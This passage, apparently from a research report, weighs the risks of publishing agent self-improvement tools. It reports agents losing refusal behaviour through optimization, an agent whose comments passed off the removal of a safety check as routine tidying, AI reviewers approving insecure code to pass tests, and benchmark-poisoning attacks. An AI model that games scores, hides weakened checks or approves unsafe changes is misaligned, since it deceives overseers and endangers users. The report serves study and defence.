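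A score can also mislead without any tampering. Suppose the shop runs the search on 50 messages, ten of them about missing parcels. All ten are from a week when the courier lost a van, so an immediate refund was right each time. The starting agent checks the tracking first and gets four of these ten right, and 30 of the other 40. The loop then finds a version that refunds every missing parcel immediately. It gets all ten right and still gets 30 of the others right, which raises the score from 34 to 40.

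The 50 held-out messages also include ten about parcels, but in these most of the parcels are merely late. The old agent gets seven of the ten right and the new one two, and both get 30 of the others right:

| Version | Messages used in the search | Held-out messages |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the tracking first | 34 of 50 (68%) | 37 of 50 (74%) |
| Refunds at once | 40 of 50 (80%) | 32 of 50 (64%) |

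The loop reports a gain of 12 points, but the agent has become 10 points worse at the work the shop will give it.

### Safe behaviour that the evaluator doesn't measure

Shao and colleagues use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in ways nobody intended. They tested agents before and after changes to the model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which an agent carries out its steps). Most agent-improvement tools don't change the model, so the results on memory and workflow are the most relevant here.

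The workflow test ran AFlow for 20 rounds on programming exercises, none of which rewarded harmful code, and kept the version that solved the most. When the original and new versions were then given requests for harmful programs, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% for the original to 5.6% for the new version, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

The new workflow looked harmless because it used a common way of improving accuracy, generating three answers and picking the best. But the selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous one. In one example, it rejected a harmless simulation and chose a program that really communicated with an attacker's server.

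The memory test used SE-Agent, a coding agent that writes down strategies from its earlier attempts. After three rounds on ordinary software problems, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Only the notes given to the model had changed.

Another experiment resembles the shop's situation. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. It behaved well until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. The customer's rating served as the agent's evaluation, and one misleading rating was enough to cause the collapse.

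Simple fixes helped only partly. When Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules, refusals recovered from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below 99.4%. Adding a safety instruction to AFlow's selection step raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%.

Safety doesn't always fall, though. When Rosser and Foerster searched for ability alone, their agents' safety scores rose slightly. The effect seems to depend on the tool and the task, so a user has to measure it. How much a drop in safety matters depends on who can give the agent instructions. A programmer who works alone may not care if an agent refuses fewer requests, but the shop's agent takes messages from strangers, some of whom will try to misuse it.

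Measuring safety once may not be enough either. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) studied agents whose tasks depended on who had permission to do what. Some time-saving changes passed every test in the original set but became unsafe when a new permission rule applied. For example, the shop's agent might save a step by remembering that a particular employee may approve refunds. This is safe until the shop makes that permission expire at the end of each shift.

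If the tool doesn't repeat its tests after the rules change, an unsafe version keeps the high score it earned under the old rules and may be chosen over a correct one. Rejecting a faulty new version doesn't help if the current version is also unsafe. In these experiments, safety improved when the tool tested against the current rules, updated the stored scores and kept a checked version to fall back on. The tasks were artificial and the tests were assumed to be correct, which a shop can't take for granted.

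### A search that stopped finding patients

In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) at Massachusetts General Hospital used Pythia, a public tool that rewrites prompts, on an agent that had to read a clinical note and decide whether the patient had a certain symptom. The loop used 200 notes for seven rounds of rewriting, and another 200 served for validation.

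The rarest of the three symptoms was brain fog, the memory and concentration problems of Long COVID, which appeared in about six of the 200 validation notes. In two of the seven rounds, the agent found none of these patients, yet its accuracy was between 95% and 97%. An agent that misses all six and raises four false alarms still labels 190 of the 200 notes correctly, an accuracy of 95%. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a summary of the study, notes that labelling every patient healthy would score 97%.

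A more informative measure is the F1 score, which ignores the easy cases that the agent correctly leaves alone:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

TP is the number of patients the agent correctly finds, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of patients it misses. An agent that finds nobody has an F1 of zero, however high its accuracy. Between the first and last rounds, F1 on the validation notes fell for all three symptoms:

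| Symptom | Share of notes | F1, round 1 | F1, round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 |

The loop kept overcorrecting. To reduce false alarms, it made the prompt so strict that the agent missed patients, and then it loosened the prompt too far. Cagan and colleagues write that performance fell more on rarer symptoms. It did fall most on brain fog, but it fell more on shortness of breath, the most common symptom, than on chest pain.

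They first tried to stabilise the search by adding a second agent that redirected the loop when results stopped improving. For brain fog, this agent achieved the best F1 on the notes used in the search, 0.47, but F1 on the validation notes fell to zero. This is the same pattern as in the invented parcel example, but in a real clinical dataset.

A simpler method prevented the collapse: after all seven rounds had finished, it chose the version with the highest F1 on the notes used in the search. For every symptom, this was the version from round one. For brain fog, the version from round two would have been better, with an F1 of 0.44 on the validation notes, but the search notes contained too few patients to reveal this. Choosing the best earlier version therefore helps guard against decline but doesn't guarantee improvement.

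### Rigged benchmarks

In the cases so far, nobody set out to harm the user. Roesner and Kohno tested whether an outsider could do so by supplying only a benchmark (the tasks and their scoring), with no control over the agent, the loop or the model. Such an attack could happen if a user downloaded a rigged benchmark or an altered copy of a well-known one.

The rigged tasks rewarded code that skipped a standard security check confirming that a program has reached the genuine website. Without that check, an attacker on the same network can impersonate the site and read or change the data sent between it and the program. After several rounds, Roesner and Kohno gave each agent ten harmless tasks that did not require skipping the check and ran each task three times.

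The attack worked on the unmodified versions of two tools, Hyperagents and SICA. In every run with the rigged tasks, their agents wrote insecure code in all 30 attempts, compared with none after a matching set of honest tasks. The effect also spread to larger programs where fetching something from a website was only a small part of the job.

The attack failed in preliminary runs on the unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine, which proposed better ways of working, such as repeated testing, but never a tool containing the insecure code. Its instructions tell the model to improve the agent's general coding ability and not to write fixes for particular problems. Roesner and Kohno then rewrote the instructions to encourage reusable pieces of code, and the attack succeeded with the model Qwen3.5-397B. The machine's developers had written the original instructions to prevent overfitting, so the protection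 against the attack seems to have been accidental.

The model mattered too. With the rewritten instructions, Sonnet 4.5 still produced safe code in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it produced insecure code every time in SICA and Hyperagents, so a good model isn't reliable protection by itself. The experiments changed both the models and the tools, so they can't show exactly how much the instructions contributed.

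Replacing the rigged benchmark did not repair the agents. Roesner and Kohno took one contaminated agent from each tool and ran several more rounds with other benchmarks. The table gives the number of insecure solutions out of 30:

| Tool | After the rigged benchmark | After an honest version | After a general security benchmark | After one designed against this flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, rewritten instructions | 30 | 28 | 27 | 8 |
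| SICA | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Hyperagents | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The contamination lasted because the insecure code works well on an honest website, so the honest benchmark didn't penalize it. AFlow's programming exercises likewise didn't penalize the loss of refusals. Only a benchmark written with knowledge of the flaw helped much, and it removed the bad instruction completely only in Hyperagents. A user who doesn't know what to look for would have to go back to a version from before the rigged benchmark.

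This is a demonstration, not a report of a real attack. Most of the flaws that Roesner and Kohno first tried did not work well, although two others later worked at least partly. Their rigged benchmarks had only five tasks, all aimed at the same flaw. Roesner and Kohno leave open whether a few rigged tasks among hundreds of legitimate ones would have the same effect. The shop would also be less exposed because it decides for itself the right answer to each of its messages.

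Outsiders can tamper with software projects as well as benchmarks. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. Of the six models they tested, the most careful refused only 7.3% of the 371 samples. When told to check whether a project was safe, it refused 69.0%, but it still accepted almost a third of the samples.

### Are these ordinary software risks?

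One reply is that these hazards are familiar, so they call for normal care and are no special reason to withhold a tool. Programmers have always written insecure code, relied on bad tests and downloaded tampered packages, and they have testing and code review to catch such mistakes.

Much of the evidence suggests that simple precautions and checks can prevent or catch these problems. Deleting the Git history closed the answer-key leak, and the record of changes exposed agent 114. Roesner and Kohno think standard security scanners would easily spot the missing website check in their contaminated agents. Review by a model is cheap. GPT 5.6 Luna examined about 1,800 samples for roughly $8 and found three quarters of the planted faults. The best auditor found 87% for $244.

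Tools can also test each change before accepting it. Shah and Kathrotia compared two searches that began with the same simple harness. One rewrote the whole harness freely. The other changed one part at a time and accepted a change only if it passed a gate, a set of checks on separate validation tasks with a limit on the text the agent could process. They then tested both harnesses on 40 held-out programming tasks, first with the model used in the search and then with a stronger one:

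| Measure | Starting harness | Free rewriting | Gated changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, original model | 5.0% | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| Tokens per task, original model | 114,800 | 451,600 | 46,700 |
| Tasks solved, stronger model | 10.0% | 30.0% | 37.5% |
| Tokens per task, stronger model | 140,400 | 284,700 | 64,800 |

The gate rejected one change that would have let the agent take 18 steps instead of 12. The extra steps raised the score on the tasks used in the search, but lowered it on the validation tasks and exceeded the cost limit. This is the kind of mistake that the parcel example describes.

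The clearest benefit was that the gated harness used less text. With the original model, it used about a tenth as much and solved one fewer of the 40 tasks. With the stronger model, it solved three more, a small difference for so few tasks. The gated search also had more trial runs (100 against 24) and made changes differently, so the results can't be attributed to the gate alone.

More importantly, this gate checked only performance and cost. It would have accepted a change that stopped the agent from refusing harmful requests, as long as the agent still solved the tasks cheaply. To protect safe behaviour, the user would have to add tests for it to the gate.

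Written rules are a poor substitute for such checks. In another of Shah and Kathrotia's tests, the loop could only add advice to a text file, which began with a rule against finishing with empty or untested work. On one group of tasks, the share of runs in which the agent finished without checking its work rose from 15% to 30%. With the same model, a check in the program code that blocked such endings reduced them to zero. Agent 114 had also broken a written instruction.

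Withholding information from the proposer also helps. *Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, 2026) describes a loop for legal work in which the proposer never sees the grading criteria or the case facts, and its edits must pass automatic checks. The complete system, which also includes legal reference material and checking tools, raised accuracy by 7 to 14 points without changing the model. An improvement loop can evidently work under these restrictions, although the result doesn't show how much gaming they prevented.

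The reply is weaker where it treats an improvement loop like a human programmer. A programmer who makes a mistake usually isn't rewarded for hiding it from the tests, but a loop keeps whatever scores well. Suppose ten versions in a run game the score in different ways, and a reviewer has a 75% chance of catching each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. The loop will select that version if its false score is the highest.

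Pressure to raise the score can also affect the reviewers. In SICA, a committee of three AI reviewers looks at every proposed change. In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three endorsed skipping the website check everywhere because it solved the benchmark. They objected only to complexity and testing. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the agent proposing the changes called the practice a "security anti-pattern", but the committee asked only for simpler wording, and the insecure instruction stayed.

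Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer with the power to reject insecure changes. In the first round, this reviewer also approved the change, reasoning that the agent would otherwise fail its tests. Half the solutions to the harmless tasks were then insecure. In the next round, the reviewer insisted on keeping the check, and all the solutions were safe. This suggests that review works better when the reviewer ignores the score, or when a fixed rule in the program blocks the change.

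Ordinary precautions can therefore prevent much of the harm. Users need to protect the logs and scoring code, test for the safe behaviour they want to preserve, and have someone who hasn't been guided by the score examine the winning version. A software company may already have people who can do this. The shop probably doesn't, and if its new agent gives away customers' addresses, it will harm people who never chose to use the tool.

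## Whether public tools speed up AI development, and whether that is bad

Agents already do part of AI research, so publishing a tool that improves them could make AI advance faster, perhaps before anyone has learned to control the results. This is a strong reason to withhold a tool only if public tools speed up AI research, the speedup is large compared with what the leading laboratories achieve privately, and faster progress is worse for safety.

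### Whether better tools mean faster research

A public tool can give AI researchers a better agent for a particular job, such as tuning a training script. The tool would matter much more if it also became better at improving agents, because each project could then start with a stronger improver than the last. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Hyperagents, the program in which one agent does a task and another, the improver, rewrites both.

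They first ran the program on two subjects at once. One was predicting whether conferences had accepted papers. The other was writing reward functions, which score a simulated four-legged robot while it learns to move. They then took the resulting agents to a third subject, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. To measure the improver's skill alone, they stopped it from changing itself and let it write new grading agents for 50 rounds. Their measure is the gain after k rounds:

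$$\text{imp@}k = s(A_k^{*}) - s(A_0)$$

Here A₀ is the grading agent at the start, and A*ₖ is the new agent that did best on a separate set of validation problems. The score s is the share of held-out solutions to which an agent gives the same grade as a human expert. Zhang and colleagues repeated each experiment five times and report medians:

| What they moved to mathematics | Gain after 50 rounds | 95% confidence interval |
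|---|---|---|
| Improver and task agent | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |
| Improver only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the improver, but not every tool produces an improver whose skills carry over like this. Zhang and colleagues also trained agents on the same two subjects with an adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, in which the step that decides what to change is fixed, and those agents gained nothing in mathematics.

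The zero in the last row exaggerates the contrast. As in the paper-review task, the first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the 0.630 comes from fixing the format. A fairer test started with ProofAutoGrader, a grader that already worked. The gains after 200 rounds were much smaller but still useful: the score rose from 0.670 to 0.700 on the test problems, and from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark, which includes the problems used in the search.

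There is also little evidence that the gains compound. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the improver rewrite itself for 200 rounds. Runs that began with the trained agents reached 0.640 and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that is not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues still think the result supports the possibility of compounding, partly because further gains become harder as scores rise. But an untrained improver that was free to change itself reached about the same score. A trained one seems to save its user the early part of the search, which speeds up research somewhat, but the speedup doesn't grow over time.

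None of these subjects is a whole research project, but writing reward functions comes closest, since AI researchers do this as part of their work. After practising on a robot that had to walk forward, the agents wrote functions for a new goal, raising the robot's body as high as possible. The median score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 of a standard function that rewarded height directly. The agents' functions scored higher because they usually taught the robot to jump instead of standing tall.

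To estimate the effect on AI research as a whole, it helps to have a model of what that research needs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, offers a simple one. AI improves because researchers find better methods and because companies train models with more computing power. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments, which Cotra assumes to be about equally important. In symbols, these assumptions give

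$$\frac{g'}{g} = \frac{g_s\sqrt{u} + g_c}{g_s + g_c}$$

where g is the old pace of progress and g′ the new one. The part of the old pace that comes from better methods is g_s, the part that comes from more training compute is g_c, and u is the factor by which researchers' own work speeds up. The square root appears because faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments.

If a public tool made every AI researcher in the world 20% more productive (u = 1.2), and methods and computing had contributed equally before, overall progress would become about 5% faster. The 20% is invented and probably high, since many researchers already have good tools. The studies of published tools measure agents' benchmark scores, and a higher score doesn't show how much more research an agent's user completes.

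### What the laboratories gain on their own

The most detailed study from inside a leading laboratory is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

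METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is very uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give results between 1.1 and 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of it.

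If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. In the equation above, with methods and computing contributing equally, doubling overall progress requires a u of 9. Allowing for other assumptions, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9, then raises her guess for the present to about 10 because each new improvement takes more work to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that the company's internal models speed them up about 12 times. People often misjudge their own productivity, and Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, but even a factor of 4 would be much larger than the 20% assumed for the hypothetical public tool.

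In *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 18 November, OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of difficult coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. The heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day on agents. These figures show that agents do a growing share of the work, but a laboratory whose agents complete twice as many tasks doesn't necessarily make discoveries twice as fast, because the remaining tasks may be the ones that limit the pace of research.

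Google DeepMind found in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview that The News International published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

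The three laboratories measured different things, so their results conflict less than the headlines suggest. Benchmark scores may also make the acceleration look larger than it is. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of tasks that agents can do inside OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmark trends imply. At an 80% success rate, the trends implied tasks 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

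Whichever side of this disagreement is right, the published tools described so far probably have not changed the pace of the leading laboratories much. If METR is right about Anthropic, a typical published tool adds little to what the laboratory already gains from its own models. If Google's October report is a better guide, even a company with excellent models and enormous computing power gained little speed from automating research, and a university's Python package is unlikely to do better.

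Public tools may matter more to developers some way behind the leaders. A company with plenty of computing power but few researchers might get from a public tool what Anthropic's staff built for themselves. That wouldn't directly advance the most capable models, but it could push the leaders to move faster.

### What Anthropic's redactions reveal

METR agreed to let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the confidential details could help other AI developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

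These categories are mostly facts about how the research is going, and none is working code. Anthropic evidently believes that competitors would benefit just from learning which approaches work and where the difficulties are. That is plausible, because a team that knows a method works can skip the months it would have spent on alternatives, much as OpenEvolve's developer could start building once Google had described AlphaEvolve.

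The redactions weaken the argument that ordinary public tools speed up AI development, because if the most valuable knowledge is still secret, what universities publish probably isn't what makes the leading laboratories fast. They also strengthen the case against a leading laboratory publishing the loop that its own researchers use, along with its instructions and the records of what had failed, since that might help its competitors considerably.

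Anthropic's decision is still poor evidence of how much publishing the information would speed up its competitors. Because it competes with them for customers, it would have a reason to keep the information secret even if publication made nobody less safe. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it. Competitors might have found it just as hard to use.

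### Whether a faster pace is worse

The main reason to worry about faster AI development is that precautions take time. Researchers have to find out how new models fail, companies have to build safeguards, and legislatures have to pass laws, and this work doesn't automatically speed up when AI development does. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that self-improving systems could change faster than people can audit them.

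Some laboratory leaders share this fear. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. He wrote that no laboratory has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, well enough to keep scaling at full speed. On the same day, OpenAI announced that its research staff now got 3.1 days of work from agents for every day of their own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

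Anthropic's safety policy also treats speed as a warning sign, setting a threshold at which AI has doubled the pace of progress compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an earlier warning threshold.

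The danger would be greatest if each speed-up led to the next. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of the current acceleration leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reaches a similarly grim conclusion (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But this doesn't prove that each speed-up will lead to the next, and Naam's comparison suggests that real research is much harder to automate than benchmarks.

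How much a public tool adds to this danger depends on how much it speeds up progress. If some dangerous ability were two years away at the present pace, doubling the pace would bring it forward by a year. The hypothetical tool described earlier, which makes progress 5% faster, would bring it forward by about five weeks. Losing five weeks of preparation matters, but it has to be weighed against any benefits the tool has for safety research and for everyone else in the meantime. Faster progress would also bring forward benefits such as new medicines.

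### Christiano's case for openness about agents

Paul Christiano argued in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, that openness about agents could make AI safer even if it sped up some AI development. Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center at the time, and he wrote the essay to explain why its evaluation team, which later became METR, should publish more of what it learned about agents.

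One of its reasons is that people prepare better for capabilities they know about. A company that underestimates its own system will take too few precautions, and a government that has never seen a capable agent is unlikely to make rules for one. Publishing test results and the agents' strengths and weaknesses lets outsiders follow progress as it happens.

Another reason concerns an overhang, meaning abilities that models already have but existing agents don't yet use. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models and very little on agents. Christiano compared the result to dry tinder, because once agents became profitable, investment would surge and developers would make all the easy improvements within a short time. Making some of those improvements earlier would leave fewer to make then, so speeding up somewhat now would slow progress later.

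Suppose better harnesses could raise a model's success rate on research tasks from 20% to 50%. If developers find and publish the improvements over three years, the rate rises by ten points a year, and everyone has time to react to each step. If nobody looks for them until the third year, the whole 30-point rise may happen within a few months.

Christiano also thought that agents were a relatively safe way to build powerful AI. An agent built from a language model works through steps and messages that people can read, while the reasoning inside one very large model is mostly hidden. So people can inspect more of a system when more of its ability comes from its harness.

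In the essay, Christiano favoured sharing evaluations and the small design improvements that were hard to separate from them. He was unsure whether better agent designs were good overall, because they would also attract investment and leave less time to respond to risks. He advised against deliberately speeding up agents for the sake of safety. So the essay is not an endorsement of publishing software that automatically searches for better agents.

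Later that year, Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts questioned the idea of an overhang. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* addressed a related claim, that a pause in AI development would end in a sudden burst of progress as developers used the hardware built in the meantime. Heninger looked for such bursts in the history of other technologies and found no clear case, which counts against treating an overhang as the normal result of delay. His finding is less convincing for harnesses, because changing a harness takes hours, while changing a factory or an aeroplane takes years.

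The larger problem is that laboratories no longer neglect agents as they did in 2023. Some researchers now spend thousands of dollars a day on them, so a public tool does less to reduce the stock of overlooked improvements. New harnesses more than doubled a small model's average score on Yang and colleagues' office tasks, so some of that stock remains.

Each new model also brings a new stock of this kind. Automatic tools strengthen Christiano's point in one way, because a few hours of search can reveal what a model can do soon after its release, before anyone relies on a low first estimate. They also let everyone who has a copy of the tool use that discovery sooner.

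In 2023, agents were too weak to do much AI research, so improving them mostly affected the agents themselves. If METR's attribution is roughly right, agents now help build the next models, so improving them can speed up the training of large models whose reasoning nobody can read. Readable steps are also less of an advantage when an automated loop writes the harness. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agent 114's comments described the removal of a safety check as routine tidying. Someone had to read the code to find the deception, though that is still much easier than finding it in a model's parameters.

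Most of the benefit from visible progress doesn't require a public tool. A developer can publish an agent's scores, its failures and an account of how much the search improved it, and keep the loop private. METR's report did something similar for Anthropic, since the public learned roughly how fast the company was moving without learning how. However, outsiders can't check such a claim, and METR acknowledges that the redactions make the public rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

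### Who can improve AI, and who can supervise them

Even if faster progress is dangerous, keeping these tools secret is also dangerous. A few companies that could improve AI much faster than anyone else might gain economic and political power that nobody could check. Public tools let universities, small firms and countries without a large AI industry improve agents for their own purposes and learn how automatic improvement works.

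Outsiders would have to close a wide gap. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have stronger models than the public does and puts their advantage in computing at about 10,000 times. That figure is a casual one from social media, but it helps illustrate how a public tool could affect the gap. If the tool doubles what both sides get from each hour of computing, the company is still 10,000 times ahead. If the company already has an equally good private tool, only the outsiders gain, and its lead falls to 5,000 times.

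Publishing the code therefore does little to create a rival to the leading laboratories. It gives many people more control over the agents they use, which is a real but more modest benefit. It could affect competition more by helping large developers and governments that already have computing power and lack only the methods.

But those users are also the ones for whom the loss of supervision matters most. METR could study Anthropic because it could visit the company, interview its staff and read its records. A legislature can summon Anthropic's executives, and Mowshowitz urges Congress to subpoena the company. Nobody can interview everyone who has downloaded a tool, however, and a group that uses an open-weight model has no AI provider monitoring it. Pachocki's proposal for a voluntary slowdown needs only a few companies to agree, and every additional developer near the frontier makes such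 an agreement harder to reach and enforce.

However, supervision of the large companies is weaker than this contrast suggests. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also notes that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions. Outside examination is a limited safeguard against a company's power when the company decides what its examiner may publish.

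Public tools are a poor remedy for this because outsiders can run them but can't use them to see what a laboratory is doing. If legislators or a regulator received METR's redacted evidence in confidence, they could check how fast Anthropic is progressing without revealing anything to its competitors.

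## What developers publish with the code, and the rules that bind them

Developers who publish an agent-improvement tool usually add precautions, such as a written warning, a container for running generated code or a check on each change. Nearly all of these protect the person who runs the tool and do little for anyone that person might defraud or hack. European and American rules require little more of anyone who gives software away.

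### How the releases compare

Shen, Li and Zhang (2026), in *SkillOpt-Lite*, describe HarnessOpt, a tool that programmers run inside the code editor VS Code to rewrite an agent's harness. The table compares it with five other tools:

| Tool | Licence | What limits the generated code | What a change must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| autoresearch | No separate licence file | Permissions that the user sets in the coding agent | The score |
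| Meta-Harness | None named in the README | Instructions that put some files off limits | An import check, a short trial and the score |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | None shown on the repository's front page | A Docker container | A check that the new agent can still edit code |
| Hyperagents | Creative Commons, non-commercial | A Docker container with network access | A check that the new version still works |
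| FAPO | Not named in the paper | A separate workspace for each task | A review by an AI agent, then the score |
| HarnessOpt | Not named in the paper | A list of files it may edit, and a sandboxed process for tests | The user's approval at the start, later a short trial and the score |

The most common practice is to run a small trial before a full evaluation. Lee and colleagues' code checks that a new harness loads, then runs it on one easy task, and only then starts the full evaluation. HarnessOpt uses five tasks for the same purpose. These trials catch code that crashes, but not harmful code that runs without errors.

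Few tools require a person to approve changes, and developers rarely discuss what a malicious user could do with the tool. GEPA and the Self-Improving Coding Agent are two more examples of this pattern. GEPA rewrites only instructions, so it needs less protection from generated code, and it keeps any new version that scores well enough. The Self-Improving Coding Agent has a committee of three AI reviewers, but no person has to approve a change before it takes effect.

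Licences vary, and some repositories may have none. An automated check by RepoPilot suggests that Karpathy add a licence file to autoresearch. Lee and colleagues had named no licence in the Meta-Harness README, its introductory file, a month after publishing the code. Both projects may still state their terms elsewhere in their repositories. Under copyright law, a developer who publishes code without a licence keeps most rights over it, so a careful company wouldn't build on it.

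Zhang and colleagues released Hyperagents under a Creative Commons licence that lets people share and adapt it only for non-commercial purposes. An online shop therefore couldn't lawfully use it to improve its help desk, but a fraud gang would probably ignore the terms. GEPA's MIT licence allows commercial use.

### The warning and the container

Zhang and colleagues publish the same warning with the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, telling users that both tools run "untrusted, model-generated code". They think this code is highly unlikely to be overtly malicious, but caution that "it may still behave destructively due to limitations in model capability or alignment". They add that anyone who uses the repository accepts the risk.

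The reassuring part of this warning applies only to the settings and models that Zhang and colleagues used. Many users will choose a different model, if only because newer ones are better. The leaked answers in Hyperagents became a problem after such a change of model.

Both tools run generated code in Docker, a program that gives software its own file system and keeps it apart from the rest of the computer. In the Hyperagents paper, Zhang and colleagues report that, beyond the restrictions Docker provides by itself, their containers had "no general external network access" and limits on the time, memory and computing power that the code could use.

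The published code appears to be less strict by default. According to its Mintlify-hosted documentation, each container starts in Docker's host mode so the agent can reach the companies that supply its models. Docker's *Host network driver* explains that a container in this mode shares the network of the computer it runs on. Generated code could then contact any website the user's computer can reach, and other programs on that computer. If the shop ran Hyperagents on the computer that holds its order database, and the database trusted local connections, a badly written agent could change real orders from inside the container.

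According to Mintlify's description, the default settings also give the container write access to the project folder. The tool restores this folder to its original state after each round, so a user might lose any edits not already committed to Git. The tool stops a rewriting step after six hours and a round of tests after five. The experiments in the paper limited memory and processor use, but the tool leaves those limits for the user to set.

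The paper and the documentation may both be accurate. Zhang and colleagues might have blocked outside connections with a firewall or through their company's network, neither of which comes with the code. The defaults may also have changed, since the documentation dates from about April 2026 and the latest version of the paper from November.

An outside developer's proposal on GitHub also suggests that Hyperagents lacks some safeguards. It offers the team a set of rules that would block network requests, confine changes to one folder and ask for approval before each change. The proposal promotes the developer's own product, so it is weak evidence, but the developer would have had little reason to make it if the tool already did these things.

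The network setting matters because the agent needs passwords, called API keys, to use commercial models. The Hyperagents README tells users to store their keys in a file in the project folder, which the container can read. Code with access to both the keys and the internet could send the keys to someone else. A safer default would limit the container's network access to the model provider and keep the keys in a separate program that forwards the agent's requests.

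Mintlify's documentation acknowledges that Docker is "not a complete security boundary". It recommends using a separate computer without sensitive data, limiting the first run to five rounds, and reviewing every change before the next round. These precautions are sound, but the tool does not enforce them.

Other tools have less separation. Kassianik and colleagues describe FAPO's arrangement as "a workspace boundary rather than an operating-system sandbox". The boundary keeps different tasks' files separate, and a reviewing agent looks for attempts to cross it, but the operating system doesn't prevent them. According to an account on DEV Community, the advice for autoresearch is to switch off all of the coding agent's permissions except editing files and running commands. That is a small restriction, since an agent that can run any command can delete files or connect to the internet without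 further permission.

### One approval or many reviews

HarnessOpt is the only tool in the table that requires a person to approve anything. It first runs the agent with its existing harness on all the training tasks and collects the records. A diagnostic agent then looks for weaknesses that appear across many tasks, such as a missing tool, and writes a plan covering the agent's memory, tools and control code. HarnessOpt shows the user this plan and changes nothing until the user accepts it.

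After that, Shen and colleagues let the loop run without the user. The loop may edit only files on a fixed list. Each new version must compile, pass the trial on five tasks and score well enough on a separate validation set. The tool can undo any edit. When the score rises by less than the margin expected from chance, the loop keeps the change only if a second, finer measure shows real progress.

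In Shen and colleagues' tests on spreadsheet tasks, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 30% to 78% once the tools had improved both its written instructions and its harness. So the tools can produce large gains with only one approval at the start. But the user approves a plan before most of the code exists. If the fourth round adds a shortcut that sends customers' addresses to an outside service, nobody has to review it.

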